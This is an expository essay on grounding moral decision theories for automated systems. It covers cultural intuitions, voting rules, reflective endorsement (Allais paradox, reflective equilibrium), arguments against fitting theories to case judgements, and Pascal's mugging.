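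Noothigattu and colleagues compared this shortcut with a fuller procedure that samples voters' rankings and holds a Borda vote, in which an option gets more points the higher each voter ranks it. The two picked the same winner in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures measure how well the shortcut reproduces a vote among the estimated voters. As Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows what the real 1.3 million people would have chosen, and about 14 answers each may be too few to estimate their weights accurately. The system also pools voters from the whole world, so a small country has almost no effect on the result, and designers who wanted to match one culture would have to average only within it.

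A system can also match a culture without anyone planning it. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, judges everyday actions described in ordinary language. Its designers gave it no general principles and trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) traced these examples to five collections of answers from paid online workers. For some collections, the only available information was that the workers came from Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform. The workers for the other collections were much like the platform's American workers, who are younger, poorer, better educated and more often white than Americans in general.

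Fraser and colleagues then gave Delphi standard moral questionnaires. It ranked personal autonomy above both religion and community, as young Americans usually do, and ranked loyalty to one's group last of five moral concerns. It agreed with every statement that required treating everyone's welfare equally, but with none that allowed harming someone for the greater good. Delphi was therefore not neutral even though culture was left out of its design, which supports the argument that designers who don't choose a culture end up with one anyway.

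These systems are now several years old, and newer work starts from general-purpose language models. *MET* (Lee, Kwon et al., 2026) adapts long English dilemmas for speakers of Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. Native speakers checked the results and made changes such as replacing Amazon with Naver or Kakao in the Korean version. Before answering, a model selects the most relevant of 37 moral theories and ways of reasoning, then reasons in the user's language.

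These instructions alone lowered the average scores of two of the three small models that Lee and colleagues tested. When they also trained the models on reasoning that had led to correct answers, scores on the adapted dilemmas rose by an average of 3.71 points out of 100, and by 12.94 points for Malay on one model. Different theories helped most in different languages. Even after training, one model scored about 68 in English, Chinese and Spanish but only 58 in Korean, Hindi and Malay.

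The higher scores are weak evidence that the models match the intuitions of any particular culture. Each dilemma comes with a description of a character's values, and the correct answer is the one that follows from those values, so a model could get every Korean question right even if it couldn't predict what most Koreans think.

### Whose intuitions represent a culture

To match a culture's intuitions, researchers first have to find out what its members think. People who visit a website about car crashes are not a random sample of their country, and those without internet access are missing. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or badly informed answers to cancel out in the average. That is reasonable for random errors, but if the sample has too many young people, views that are more common among the young will be overrepresented however many people answer.

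Matching a theory to a culture's intuitions also requires deciding who belongs to that culture. Lee and colleagues use language as a stand-in for culture and include every region where people speak a given language, so Madrid and Mexico City count as the same culture. Using countries instead would separate the two cities, but it would also group every national minority with the majority.

One alternative is to ask the people whom a decision affects, whatever their culture. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom compared as many as 100 pairs of options. The resulting models predicted the voters' choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. This approach works well when it is obvious who is affected, but it aims to match the judgement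 of a particular group of people rather than that of a culture.

Some decisions involve people from more than one culture. Suppose a theory matched to the Machiguenga advises a proposer to offer 20 per cent, and the responder is a visitor with an a of 0.5. The visitor rejects anything below 25 per cent, so both get nothing. The advice was sound among the Machiguenga, but here it also has to take account of the visitor's a. Neither culture's intuitions settle whose idea of a fair offer is right.

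Members of a single culture disagree too, and averaging can hide this. Suppose half the members of a community give a weight of 2 to being young and 0 to being old, while the other half do the reverse. The average weight is 1 for each, so a theory built on the averages ranks saving a young person and saving an old one equally, though no member of the community does. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a handful of models might represent the voters more accurately than one, but somebody would then have to combine the models' outputs.

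### Combining groups that disagree

Majority vote, an obvious way to combine them, can produce inconsistent results even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three communities of equal size share a supply of donated kidneys and rank three possible recipients as follows.

| Community | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | youngest patient | longest-waiting patient | sickest patient |
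| East | longest-waiting patient | sickest patient | youngest patient |
| South | sickest patient | youngest patient | longest-waiting patient |

Of the three communities, North and South prefer the youngest patient to the longest-waiting one, North and East prefer the longest-waiting patient to the sickest, and East and South prefer the sickest to the youngest. These majority preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. If the communities vote on two patients first and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose who gets the kidney. For example, the sickest patient wins if the first vote is between the youngest and the longest-waiting, but the youngest wins if it is between the longest-waiting and the sickest.

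A Borda vote avoids the circle, but here it ties all three patients. Its result can also depend on options that don't win. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With 4 points for first place down to 0 for last, x beats y by 6 points to 5. If u and v become unavailable, y wins by 3 points to 2, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y.

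Adding utilities can break the tie because it takes account of how strongly each community feels. Suppose every community gives 10 to its first choice, 5 to its second and 0 to its third, except that South gives its second choice, the youngest patient, 9 because it likes him almost as much as the sickest. The youngest patient then wins with 19, against 15 for each of the others. But if East doubles all its numbers, the longest-waiting patient wins with 25, even though East's ranking hasn't changed. It is hard to say what would show that East's members care twice as much.

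The system that Noothigattu and colleagues built has a similar problem. It infers larger weights for people who answer more consistently, so these people have more influence on the average. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that all the common voting rules pick the same winner once the weights are averaged. The rules agree because a single set of weights always produces a ranking without cycles. The averaging has already removed any cycle among the original voters and settled their disagreement.

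*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) looks for voting rules whose results come as close as possible to an approximate true ethical principle. This standard makes sense if votes are imperfect evidence about something that all the voters are trying to get right. Someone who favours local intuitions because they think there is no moral truth beyond them cannot use it, and would need to defend a voting rule as fair instead.

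### Oppressive norms

Some cultures have norms that oppress people. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, imagine a culture that places less value on the lives of an ethnic minority. Self-driving cars programmed to match its intuitions would give those lives less weight too. Designers could leave ethnicity out of their questions, as the Moral Machine did, but Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reply that this is an ethical choice. Leaving it out makes the system a less accurate record of the culture, and the culture's other preferences still go unexamined.

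The underlying objection is that facts about what people value do not by themselves imply anything about what is right. Getting from "most people here approve of this" to "this is right" requires a moral premise. The premise that machines ought to reflect the values people actually have is inadequate, because many people cheat and some societies have condoned slavery.

A supporter of matching a culture's intuitions can argue that people have a claim to be governed by norms they recognize. But this moral principle is supposed to hold everywhere, including in cultures that reject it, so the case for matching local intuitions depends on at least one principle that is not local. The principle also counts against some oppressive norms, because it applies to ethnic minorities, who may not recognize the norms that the majority imposes on them.

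Kim, Donaldson and Hooker would give local values a smaller role. They think general principles should set the conditions an action has to meet, and that facts about people's values and behaviour help to show whether it meets them. They discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Keeping right is a good rule where everyone else does, because it avoids getting in people's way. Where pedestrians keep left, the same principle would require the wheelchair to keep left. Many cultural differences may be like this, including those over what counts as an insult or a promise. The approach may not settle whether to lie for a brother, since people who disagree about that may agree on all the facts.

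Supporters of matching cultures can instead use certain basic rights to limit local norms. The theory would first rule out any action that violates those rights and then use local intuitions to choose among the rest. One hospital could favour younger patients and another those who have waited longer, but neither could rank patients by ethnicity. The rights would act as moral constraints, like the ban on the surgeon's operation.

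The floor needs a justification, and universal agreement is unlikely to provide one. A society that ranks patients by ethnicity probably does not recognize a right against such ranking, so agreement would be missing in the cases the floor is meant to rule out.

The floor could instead rest on arguments that do not depend on anyone's culture. Supporters would then have to accept that people can sometimes judge a culture from outside, which seemed inconsistent with the main argument for matching local intuitions. But they can accept this and still leave some questions to local intuitions. The arguments against slavery, for example, may be good enough to override any local norm even if the arguments for favouring younger patients are not. Local intuitions would decide only the questions that independent arguments leave open, and how many remain would depend on how good those arguments are.

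A third option is to derive the floor from people's claim to be governed by norms they recognize. People can hardly have such norms unless they are free to criticize the existing ones, help change them, and leave if that fails. These freedoms would protect a minority that objects to its treatment. They would do much less for people who have come to believe they deserve to be last in line for a kidney, because those people recognize the norm and don't want to change it. To help them, the floor would have to take account of what they would think if they knew more and had considered the alternatives, as well as what they think now.

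## The case for matching choices people endorse after reflection

Someone who believes her group deserves to be last in line for a kidney may change her mind if she learns that the usual reason for the ranking is false, or if she asks whether she would accept the same treatment for her daughter. Some people therefore think a decision theory should match the choices people endorse after reflection rather than their present intuitions.

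The choices people endorse after reflection can differ a lot from their first reactions. Decision theorists' best-known example is the Allais paradox, which involves two choices between gambles for money. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of decision theory, reversed one of his choices after thinking it through.

### The Allais paradox

During a lunch break at a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to make two hypothetical choices, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Allais's prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, which Savage later restated in dollars.

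| Choice | Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| First | Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| First | Gamble 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | Gamble 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing |
| Second | Gamble 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as Savage did. In the first choice, they don't want to risk losing a certain fortune. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, so they give up one percentage point of probability for a much larger prize.

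No utilities make this pair of choices maximize expected utility. Let u(0), u(0.5) and u(2.5) be the utilities of winning nothing, half a million and two and a half million. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires:

u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.89 u(0.5) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(0.5) from both sides leaves:

0.11 u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.01 u(0)

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires:

0.10 u(2.5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(0.5) + 0.89 u(0)

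Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves:

0.10 u(2.5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(0.5)

This is the reverse of the first result, so the two cannot both hold. For example, if u(0) is 0 and u(2.5) is 1, the first choice requires u(0.5) to be above 10/11 and the second requires it to be below 10/11. Changing the utilities, as Bernoulli did for the lottery ticket, does not remove the contradiction.

The conflict comes from the Independence axiom. For any gambles p, q and r, and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, the axiom is:

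p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r

Here αp + (1 − α)r means a chance α of playing p and otherwise playing r. Let L be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Gambles 1 and 2 both have an 89 per cent chance of paying $500,000. In the remaining 11 per cent of cases, Gamble 1 also pays $500,000, while Gamble 2 gives L. Gambles 3 and 4 differ in the same way, but the other 89 per cent pays nothing. By Independence, the 89 per cent that each pair shares makes no difference, so anyone who prefers a sure $500,000 to L should choose Gambles 1 and 3, and anyone who prefers L should choose Gambles 2 and 4.

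This argument assumes that a gamble whose prize is another gamble is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that someone could reject this assumption and keep Independence. Most decision theorists who want a theory that fits the common choices give up Independence instead, perhaps mainly because the resulting theories are easier to develop mathematically.

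At the same conference, the French engineer Morlat described a choice between a 1 per cent risk of the guillotine with a 50 per cent chance of 2,000 francs, and a 2 per cent risk with a 50 per cent chance of a million. Many people he asked refused the extra risk, but accepted it for the same gain when the risks were 49 and 50 per cent. This pair of choices also violates expected utility theory, and Morlat did not think it unreasonable.

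### Savage's reversal

Savage had just presented axioms that ruled out his own answers. He later restated the gambles as a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

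Savage reasoned that if one of tickets 12 to 100 came up, his choice of gamble would make no difference in either situation. He could therefore consider only tickets 1 to 11, where both choices are between a sure $500,000 and a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He still felt drawn to his original answers, but thought he had corrected an error.

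He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, because a total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any higher. The man then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine whether Savage's reasoning corrected an error, and they find nothing wrong with the reasoning itself. Savage prefers Gamble 3 assuming one of the first eleven tickets is drawn, and is indifferent assuming any other ticket is. Since one of the first eleven might be drawn, he prefers Gamble 3 overall. Each step seems right to him, so he does not need the premise that rationality requires this preference.

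But these steps only give him a new preference for Gamble 3, without removing his old preference for Gamble 4. On Broome's account, which Dietrich and colleagues adopt, reasoning can create attitudes but not eliminate them. Savage lost one of the two preferences after noticing that they conflicted, but the argument does not explain why he lost the old one, especially since the new one rested on his immediate reaction to the choice between a sure $500,000 and a gamble.

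Dietrich and colleagues also find no error of the kind behavioural economists cite when they propose policies to correct people's choices. Savage knew all the prizes and probabilities when he first answered, and he had not miscalculated or lost his self-control. He got different answers when he looked at the same gambles in two ways, and he approved of the way that resembled his own theory. Another person might follow every step and still keep Gamble 4, or switch to Gamble 3 and then switch back after seeing the percentages again.

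The tickets can also be assigned differently. In 1972, Hagen pointed out that Gamble 4's ten winning tickets could be numbers 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11. The probabilities stay the same, but Gambles 3 and 4 now give the same result only on tickets 12 to 90, and the remaining tickets no longer resemble the first choice. Mongin therefore regards Savage's argument as specious.

Savage could reply that if only prizes and probabilities matter, moving the winning tickets cannot make Gamble 4 better, so an answer reached with his table also holds for Hagen's. This reply is valid, but it requires people to accept both that the arrangement of tickets is irrelevant and that they should ignore shared tickets. Someone who saw only Hagen's table might never have reversed her choice. Researchers who want to know what people endorse after reflection therefore cannot assume that presenting the problem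 one way is enough.

### Allais and the choices of careful people

Allais wanted to know whether a rational person should follow expected utility theory. Economists now usually cite the Allais paradox as evidence that the theory describes people badly, but Mongin shows that most people at the Paris conference already accepted this. The economist Paul Samuelson told them that the theory was rather insignificant as an explanation of real behaviour, and he defended it only as a norm.

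In Mongin's reconstruction, Allais starts by defining a rational person abstractly, as someone who has consistent preferences and uses objective probabilities when they are available. She also never prefers one gamble to a second if the second gives her a better chance of reaching some level of winnings and at least as good a chance of reaching every other level. This definition allows someone to choose Gambles 1 and 4, so expected utility theory does not follow from it.

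Savage could object that the definition is too short and should include Independence. Allais therefore adds what he calls an "experimental definition of rationality," which involves finding rational people and observing what they choose. He claims that very prudent people who understand probability, and whom everyone considers rational, choose Gambles 1 and 4.

One reason they do so is that Gamble 1 is certain. Another is that the parts of a gamble can affect each other's value. An 11 per cent chance of $500,000 has a different value when the other 89 per cent also pays $500,000 than when it pays nothing. Someone who accepts this rejects Independence rather than being confused about how to apply it.

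Mongin thinks these reasons show at most that a rational person may choose Gambles 1 and 4. To show that some people would be irrational to choose otherwise, Allais needs to consider the people as well as the choices. Mongin reads him as thinking that a rational person makes her choices fit general rules she is prepared to defend. If her rule is to take a sure fortune whenever she can get one, choosing Gamble 2 would break it.

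Careful people are hard to identify without assuming what they will choose. Allais picked them himself in 1952, when he sent a questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter version to members of his seminar. Of the responses he analysed, 46 per cent violated expected utility in the Allais paradox. But being a respected economist or a good student is weak evidence of being rational about gambles.

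Mongin proposes a better method, in which participants first choose between gambles, then rate general rules such as Independence and "prefer certainty", and finally choose between new gambles. Those whose final choices fit the rules they endorsed count as rational. Savage and Allais could both pass this test, although they endorsed different rules. Experimenters have tried several versions of this method, with mixed results.

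### Standing by a choice

Savage and Allais disagreed about Independence, but both thought that a person's considered choices mattered more than her first reactions. According to Dietrich and colleagues, the economist Itzhak Gilboa built this idea into his definition of rationality, on which behaviour is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it when shown an analysis of it. Gilboa thinks decision theorists should "preach" their classical theory, and that it succeeds as a norm if people who hear it explained want to change their choices to fit it.

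Gilboa's definition makes rationality relative to the person. Choosing Gamble 4 after Gamble 1 was irrational for Savage, who wanted to change his choice, but not for Allais, who did not. A theory built on this definition would include Independence for Savage but not for Allais.

The same test applies to moral choices. Suppose a woman thinks the surgeon must not cut up his visitor. Someone explains to her that five people will die instead of one if the surgeon refrains, and that a flat ban on killing would leave the trolley driver with no permissible option. If she gives up the flat ban but still thinks the surgeon must refrain, a theory should match that judgement. Now suppose a Norwegian wants Norwegians to get kidneys first, but drops this preference when he realizes he would be outraged if a Swedish hospital put Swedes first. A theory should not match the preference he dropped.

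This gives a reason to treat the two intuitions differently, regardless of how many people share each one. It also respects people's own standards, since neither person has to defer to an expert. But the result depends on how people respond to the arguments. If the Norwegian hears them all and still wants to favour Norwegians, the proposal gives no further reason to exclude his view.

Gilboa recognizes that a stubborn or inattentive person could also pass his test by never changing their answers. Mongin's method partly deals with this by giving people unfamiliar gambles in the second round, so they have to apply their rule and can't just repeat their earlier answers.

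### Extrapolated volition

Often nobody can explain the arguments to the people a decision affects, because there may be too little time or too many people, or the arguments may be too difficult. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would act where those wishes agreed, rather than on what people want now or what its designers think is right.

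The idea is most plausible when someone is wrong about a simple fact. A man might ask for the box on the left because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in the box on the right. He would ask for the other box if he knew, and giving him that one seems to respect his wishes better than doing what he asked.

Extrapolation is less plausible when the predicted change is large. Suppose the surgeon's software predicts that the young man would agree to give up his organs after thinking about ethics for a hundred years. He refuses now, and he cannot check the prediction. Under Gilboa's test, he hears the argument and can reject it, but extrapolation could override his refusal because a hypothetical version of him would agree.

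One response is to use extrapolation only to decide what people should want, and to keep their present consent as a moral constraint on what anyone may do to them. But this constraint needs its own justification. If it rests on people's present intuitions, the theory no longer aims to match only their extrapolated wishes. If it rests instead on what they would want after thinking longer, the young man is protected only if he is predicted to endorse the constraint.

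### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a more developed account of how reflection should proceed. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace it to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference. John Rawls named it reflective equilibrium and used it to justify his theory of justice. A person starts with her judgements on a subject and looks for principles that systematize them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, she changes one or the other until her judgements and principles fit.

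The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes judgements as the views a person actually holds, whether general or about particular cases, and principles as candidate representations of her outlook. So Savage's attachment to Independence was a judgement, although Independence was also part of his theory. Mongin treats Savage's reversal as a simple case of reflective equilibrium, in which Savage tested one rule against one pair of choices and kept the rule.

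*Reflective Equilibrium Without Intuitions?* (Brun, 2013) illustrates this with an example from ethics. A man supports gay marriage because he thinks adults may make whatever arrangements they consent to. He also thinks polygamy is wrong, and then notices that his principle permits it. He can restrict the principle or give up the judgement. If he gives up the judgement, he should be able to explain why. He may never have held it firmly, for example, or he may now regard it as a prejudice of his culture.

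Brun argues that reaching equilibrium takes more than consistency, which anyone could achieve by dropping every awkward judgement. His account has four requirements:

- The judgements have to follow from the principles, though not always by strict deduction.
- Some of the judgements need a little credibility of their own, because fitting together cannot by itself make a set of baseless claims credible.
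- The result has to respect the judgements the person started with, so that she does not end up with a theory of something else.
- The theory has to have virtues such as simplicity and wide scope, so that it is more than a list of her opinions.

Brun also argues that the starting judgements need not be intuitions. They can come from anywhere, including an earlier theory, as long as the person has some commitment to them. If so, evidence that intuitions are unreliable does not automatically discredit the method. Critics doubt that adjusting unreliable judgements to fit one another makes them much more reliable.

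### A formal model

The usual descriptions of the method leave a lot open, such as when to give up a judgement rather than a principle. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turn it into a model that a computer can run. The model starts with a person's commitments, then alternately adjusts her theory and her commitments. It trades off three quantities:

- *account*, how well the theory covers her current commitments
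- *systematicity*, how much the theory unifies
- *faithfulness*, how close her current commitments are to those she started with

A simplified example shows the trade-off between fitting moral judgements and unifying them. Suppose a woman shares Thomson's judgements about the two transplant cases and the two trolley cases. She considers the theory that one should save the most lives, which fits two of her four judgements, and a list of four separate rules, which fits all four but does not unify them.

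| Theory and judgements | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives, keep all four judgements | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Save the most lives, reverse both transplant judgements | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Four separate rules, keep all four judgements | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

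With the first set of weights, she first chooses a theory to fit her existing judgements. Saving the most lives scores 0.56 on account and systematicity together, and the list scores 0.44, so she chooses saving the most lives. She then adjusts her judgements to fit the theory. Reversing the two transplant judgements scores 0.5 on account and faithfulness, and keeping them scores 0.4, so she reverses them. Nothing changes after that, and she concludes that the surgeon should operate. With the second set of weights, she chooses the list, keeps her judgements and concludes that he should not. Her conclusion therefore depends on the weights, which the method does not specify.

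According to DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a summary of the paper, the process necessarily reaches a fixed point, where further adjustment changes nothing. Beisbart and colleagues also ran computer simulations and concluded that adjusting commitments and theory to each other can improve a person's commitments, as supporters of the method had claimed. This is some evidence that the method does more than organize what people already think. But the model contains only commitments and a theory, with no independent record of what is right, so the simulations cannot show that the improved commitments are closer to the truth.

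Different people may also reach different fixed points. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which every member was certain to reach equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how members deliberated, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. If real communities behave like the model, a hospital that matched its patients' reflective judgements would still have to combine conflicting rankings, and would still face the problems with voting.

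### Reflection by researchers and designers

Reflection can involve more than one person. *Computational ethics* (2022), by Awad, Levine and colleagues, proposes a shared process of reflection for designing AI systems. Researchers would state moral principles and people's judgements precisely enough to program, evaluate what the resulting system does, and revise. They would repeat this until the principles cohered with measurements of representative moral intuitions.

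Their main example is kidney exchange, where a program matches donors to compatible patients. Maximizing the number of transplants seems a good start, but several sets of matches may reach the same maximum and give kidneys to different people. Designers might use the public's judgements to break the tie, and decide to favour patients in better general health. When they evaluate the program, they might find that it disadvantages poor patients, who tend to have more illnesses. They would change the rule and test it again.

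The designers would probably not have noticed this by thinking about one pair of patients at a time. The loop can also reveal criteria people already use. In a pandemic, clinicians may allocate ventilators by principles they have never stated. Awad and colleagues suggest that machine learning could detect these principles in past decisions, so that ethicists and clinicians, with public input, could judge whether they are sound or just biases.

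However, this relies mostly on researchers' reflection, because the public supplies intuitions but researchers see most of the consequences and make most of the revisions. People who said they favoured healthier patients might or might not have changed their minds if they had learned about the effect on the poor. To match choices that people themselves endorse, the designers would have to go back and tell them about that effect.

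### What a usable procedure would need

To use the choices people endorse after reflection as a target, designers would have to settle several things before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could keep presenting arguments until people gave the answers the designers wanted.

Matching the choices people endorse after reflection requires a fixed procedure that specifies which problems people see, in what form, and what counts as endorsing a choice. For the Allais gambles, this means deciding whether to show percentages, Savage's tickets, Hagen's tickets or all three. Mongin's sequence of choices, rules and new choices is a reasonable model. Researchers could extend it to moral cases by asking people to rate rules about killing and then judge cases they have not seen.

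The arguments also have to be balanced. Whether people chose Gambles 1 and 4 or Gambles 1 and 3, they should hear both Savage's case for ignoring shared tickets and Allais's reply that the parts of a gamble affect each other's value. Balance is harder to define in ethics, where one side may have more or better arguments. Giving each side equal time would then make the weaker side look stronger than it is.

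Reflection needs a stopping rule because people can always hear another argument, a possibility the formal model leaves out. Savage stopped after drawing one table. Designers could stop once someone has given consistent answers to new problems in two successive rounds, though this would sometimes record a view that a third round would have changed. They could retest a sample of people months later to see how often this happens.

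Finally, designers have to check that the result does not depend on what people considered first or who persuaded them. They could randomly assign some participants to consider the transplant case before any principles, and others to consider the principle of saving the most lives before any cases. They could also have different people present the same arguments, including some who disagree with them. If the groups reach different judgements, the designers have not found a single set of choices for the theory to match.

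## The case against fitting a theory to judgements about cases

People who want a theory to match universal intuitions, a culture's intuitions or considered choices all assume that a theory gains support when it reproduces a judgement about a case. Some decision theorists reject this assumption. They think a theory should rest on the reasons for and against an action, and that a judgement such as "the surgeon must not operate" is at most a conclusion the theory might reach.

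### The argument from reasons

DiGiovanni (2026), a researcher at the non-profit Center on Long-Term Risk, argues against fitting a decision theory to judgements about cases in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. He imagines a friend who spent the weekend at a casino, playing a dice game whose odds he could not work out. The friend says it seemed obvious that he should play, so it makes sense to put a higher probability on the outcomes where he wins. This is backwards, because the friend needs the probabilities to find out whether he should play.

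DiGiovanni thinks philosophers make a mistake when they decide what someone should choose in a case and then look for a theory that gives this answer. An action needs reasons, which are features of the situation that make the action worth choosing. To judge that a person should do A is only to claim that she has decisive reasons to do A. The judgement can't be one of those reasons, just as a jury's guilty verdict can't be evidence against the defendant. If the judgement justifies anything, the justification comes from the reasons it refers to.

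Some reasons, by contrast, seem right without further justification. DiGiovanni's example is that one should prefer A to B if A would certainly cause better consequences.

He still thinks intuitions about cases can help people find reasons. A woman who feels sure that the surgeon must not operate should ask what is wrong with operating. Perhaps killing one person is worse than letting five die, or perhaps the young man's organs are his to refuse. She then considers whether each reason seems right in itself and fits with the other reasons she accepts. If she decides that neither has any weight, she cannot count her feeling that operating is obviously wrong as a third reason.

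DiGiovanni's view differs from Singer's proposal to start again from self-evident axioms, because DiGiovanni does not rank general principles above particular judgements. He accepts a reason that is vague, or that applies to a single situation, as long as it identifies what makes the action worth choosing. He also does not think a precise, general theory is better supported merely because it gives the answers he likes.

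### Expressing a norm and predicting one

DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways of appealing to an intuition. The first is to express a norm, as when someone says it is arbitrary to give the six sides of an ordinary die unequal probabilities. DiGiovanni thinks it is a mistake to ask how reliable this intuition is, because she is not forecasting anything. The second is to predict what she would conclude after more thought, as in "I feel strongly that I should refuse, so I would probably find good reasons to refuse if I thought for longer." This forecast is only as reliable as her record with similar forecasts.

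The argument from reasons applies to judgements about cases when people use those judgements to express norms. It also applies to reflective equilibrium as philosophers usually understand it, where judgements about cases and principles support each other directly. In the computer model that Beisbart, Betz and Brun built, for example, a theory scores higher the more of a person's judgements it covers. Letting the person revise her judgements does not answer DiGiovanni's objection, because the ones she keeps still count as support. He does not object to moving between cases and principles to discover reasons, but would prefer to call that something else.

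DiGiovanni also objects, more tentatively, that people start from different intuitions, so the usual method seems to imply that there is no fact about which decision theory is correct. He thinks this could be true but probably isn't, and he doesn't want a method that assumes it.

### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a woman can save one life for certain. A stranger offers her a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives instead, and she knows he is telling the truth. The expected number of lives saved is 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion, so a theory that maximizes expected lives saved recommends accepting. Most people would refuse. Philosophers call such offers Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternity in heaven is worth more than any earthly reward.

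Capping utility gives the answer people want. If each life saved adds 1 to utility up to a maximum of 10¹⁵, the gamble is worth 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹⁵ = 0.00001 and saving one life is worth 1, so she should refuse the gamble. Any cap below 10²⁰ gives the same result.

But the stranger can improve the odds. If he offers a chance of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²), the gamble is worth 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000, and she should accept. To refuse, she has to lower the cap below a trillion. If he offers one in a billion, she has to lower it below a billion, and then saving all eight billion people alive is no better than saving one billion of them. A utility function that levels off gradually would still rank saving eight billion above saving one billion, but it has to make enormous numbers of extra lives count for little.

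DiGiovanni's version involves a trillion-sided die, a $5,000 donation and a promise to turn the accessible universe into a utopia. He objects to capping utilities because they are supposed to represent how much a person values outcomes, and those values are supposed to be her reasons for refusing to donate. If she chooses the cap to make refusing the right choice, she has learned nothing about how valuable lives are.

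She could instead ask directly whether a utopia is a trillion times better than saving a life. If she thinks about what makes lives valuable and concludes that it isn't, she has a reason to refuse, and a capped utility function can fairly represent it. She might also find a structural argument, such as one DiGiovanni cites by Russell and Isaacs. They argue that maximizing expected utility without a cap violates a form of the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who prefers A however an event turns out should prefer A overall. If she finds no such reason and doesn't expect to, DiGiovanni thinks her feeling carries no weight. He admits that he might still refuse to pay in this position, but says he would have to call his refusal irrational.

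This criticism assumes that utilities measure value. On the orthodox view, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, they only summarize a person's preferences between gambles. Refusing the stranger is one of those preferences, so it is not backwards to use it in setting her utilities. DiGiovanni sees the conflict and rejects the orthodox view. Defenders of the orthodox view can keep the cap, but they cannot use it to explain why she refuses, since saying that her utility is capped only restates that she refuses.

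### The price of each way out

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that every answer to offers like the following has consequences that are hard to accept. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the man's ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

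Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of three properties:

- It is *reckless*: for any payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the first payoff for certain.
- It is *timid*: in some cases, no finite increase in a payoff can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- It is *non-transitive*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

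The proof uses the same kind of swaps as the devil's offer. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. The devil can therefore keep lowering the probability and still make each ticket better than the last. If each swap cuts the probability by 0.1 per cent of its current value, it falls from certainty to 10⁻²⁰ in about 46,000 swaps. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless.

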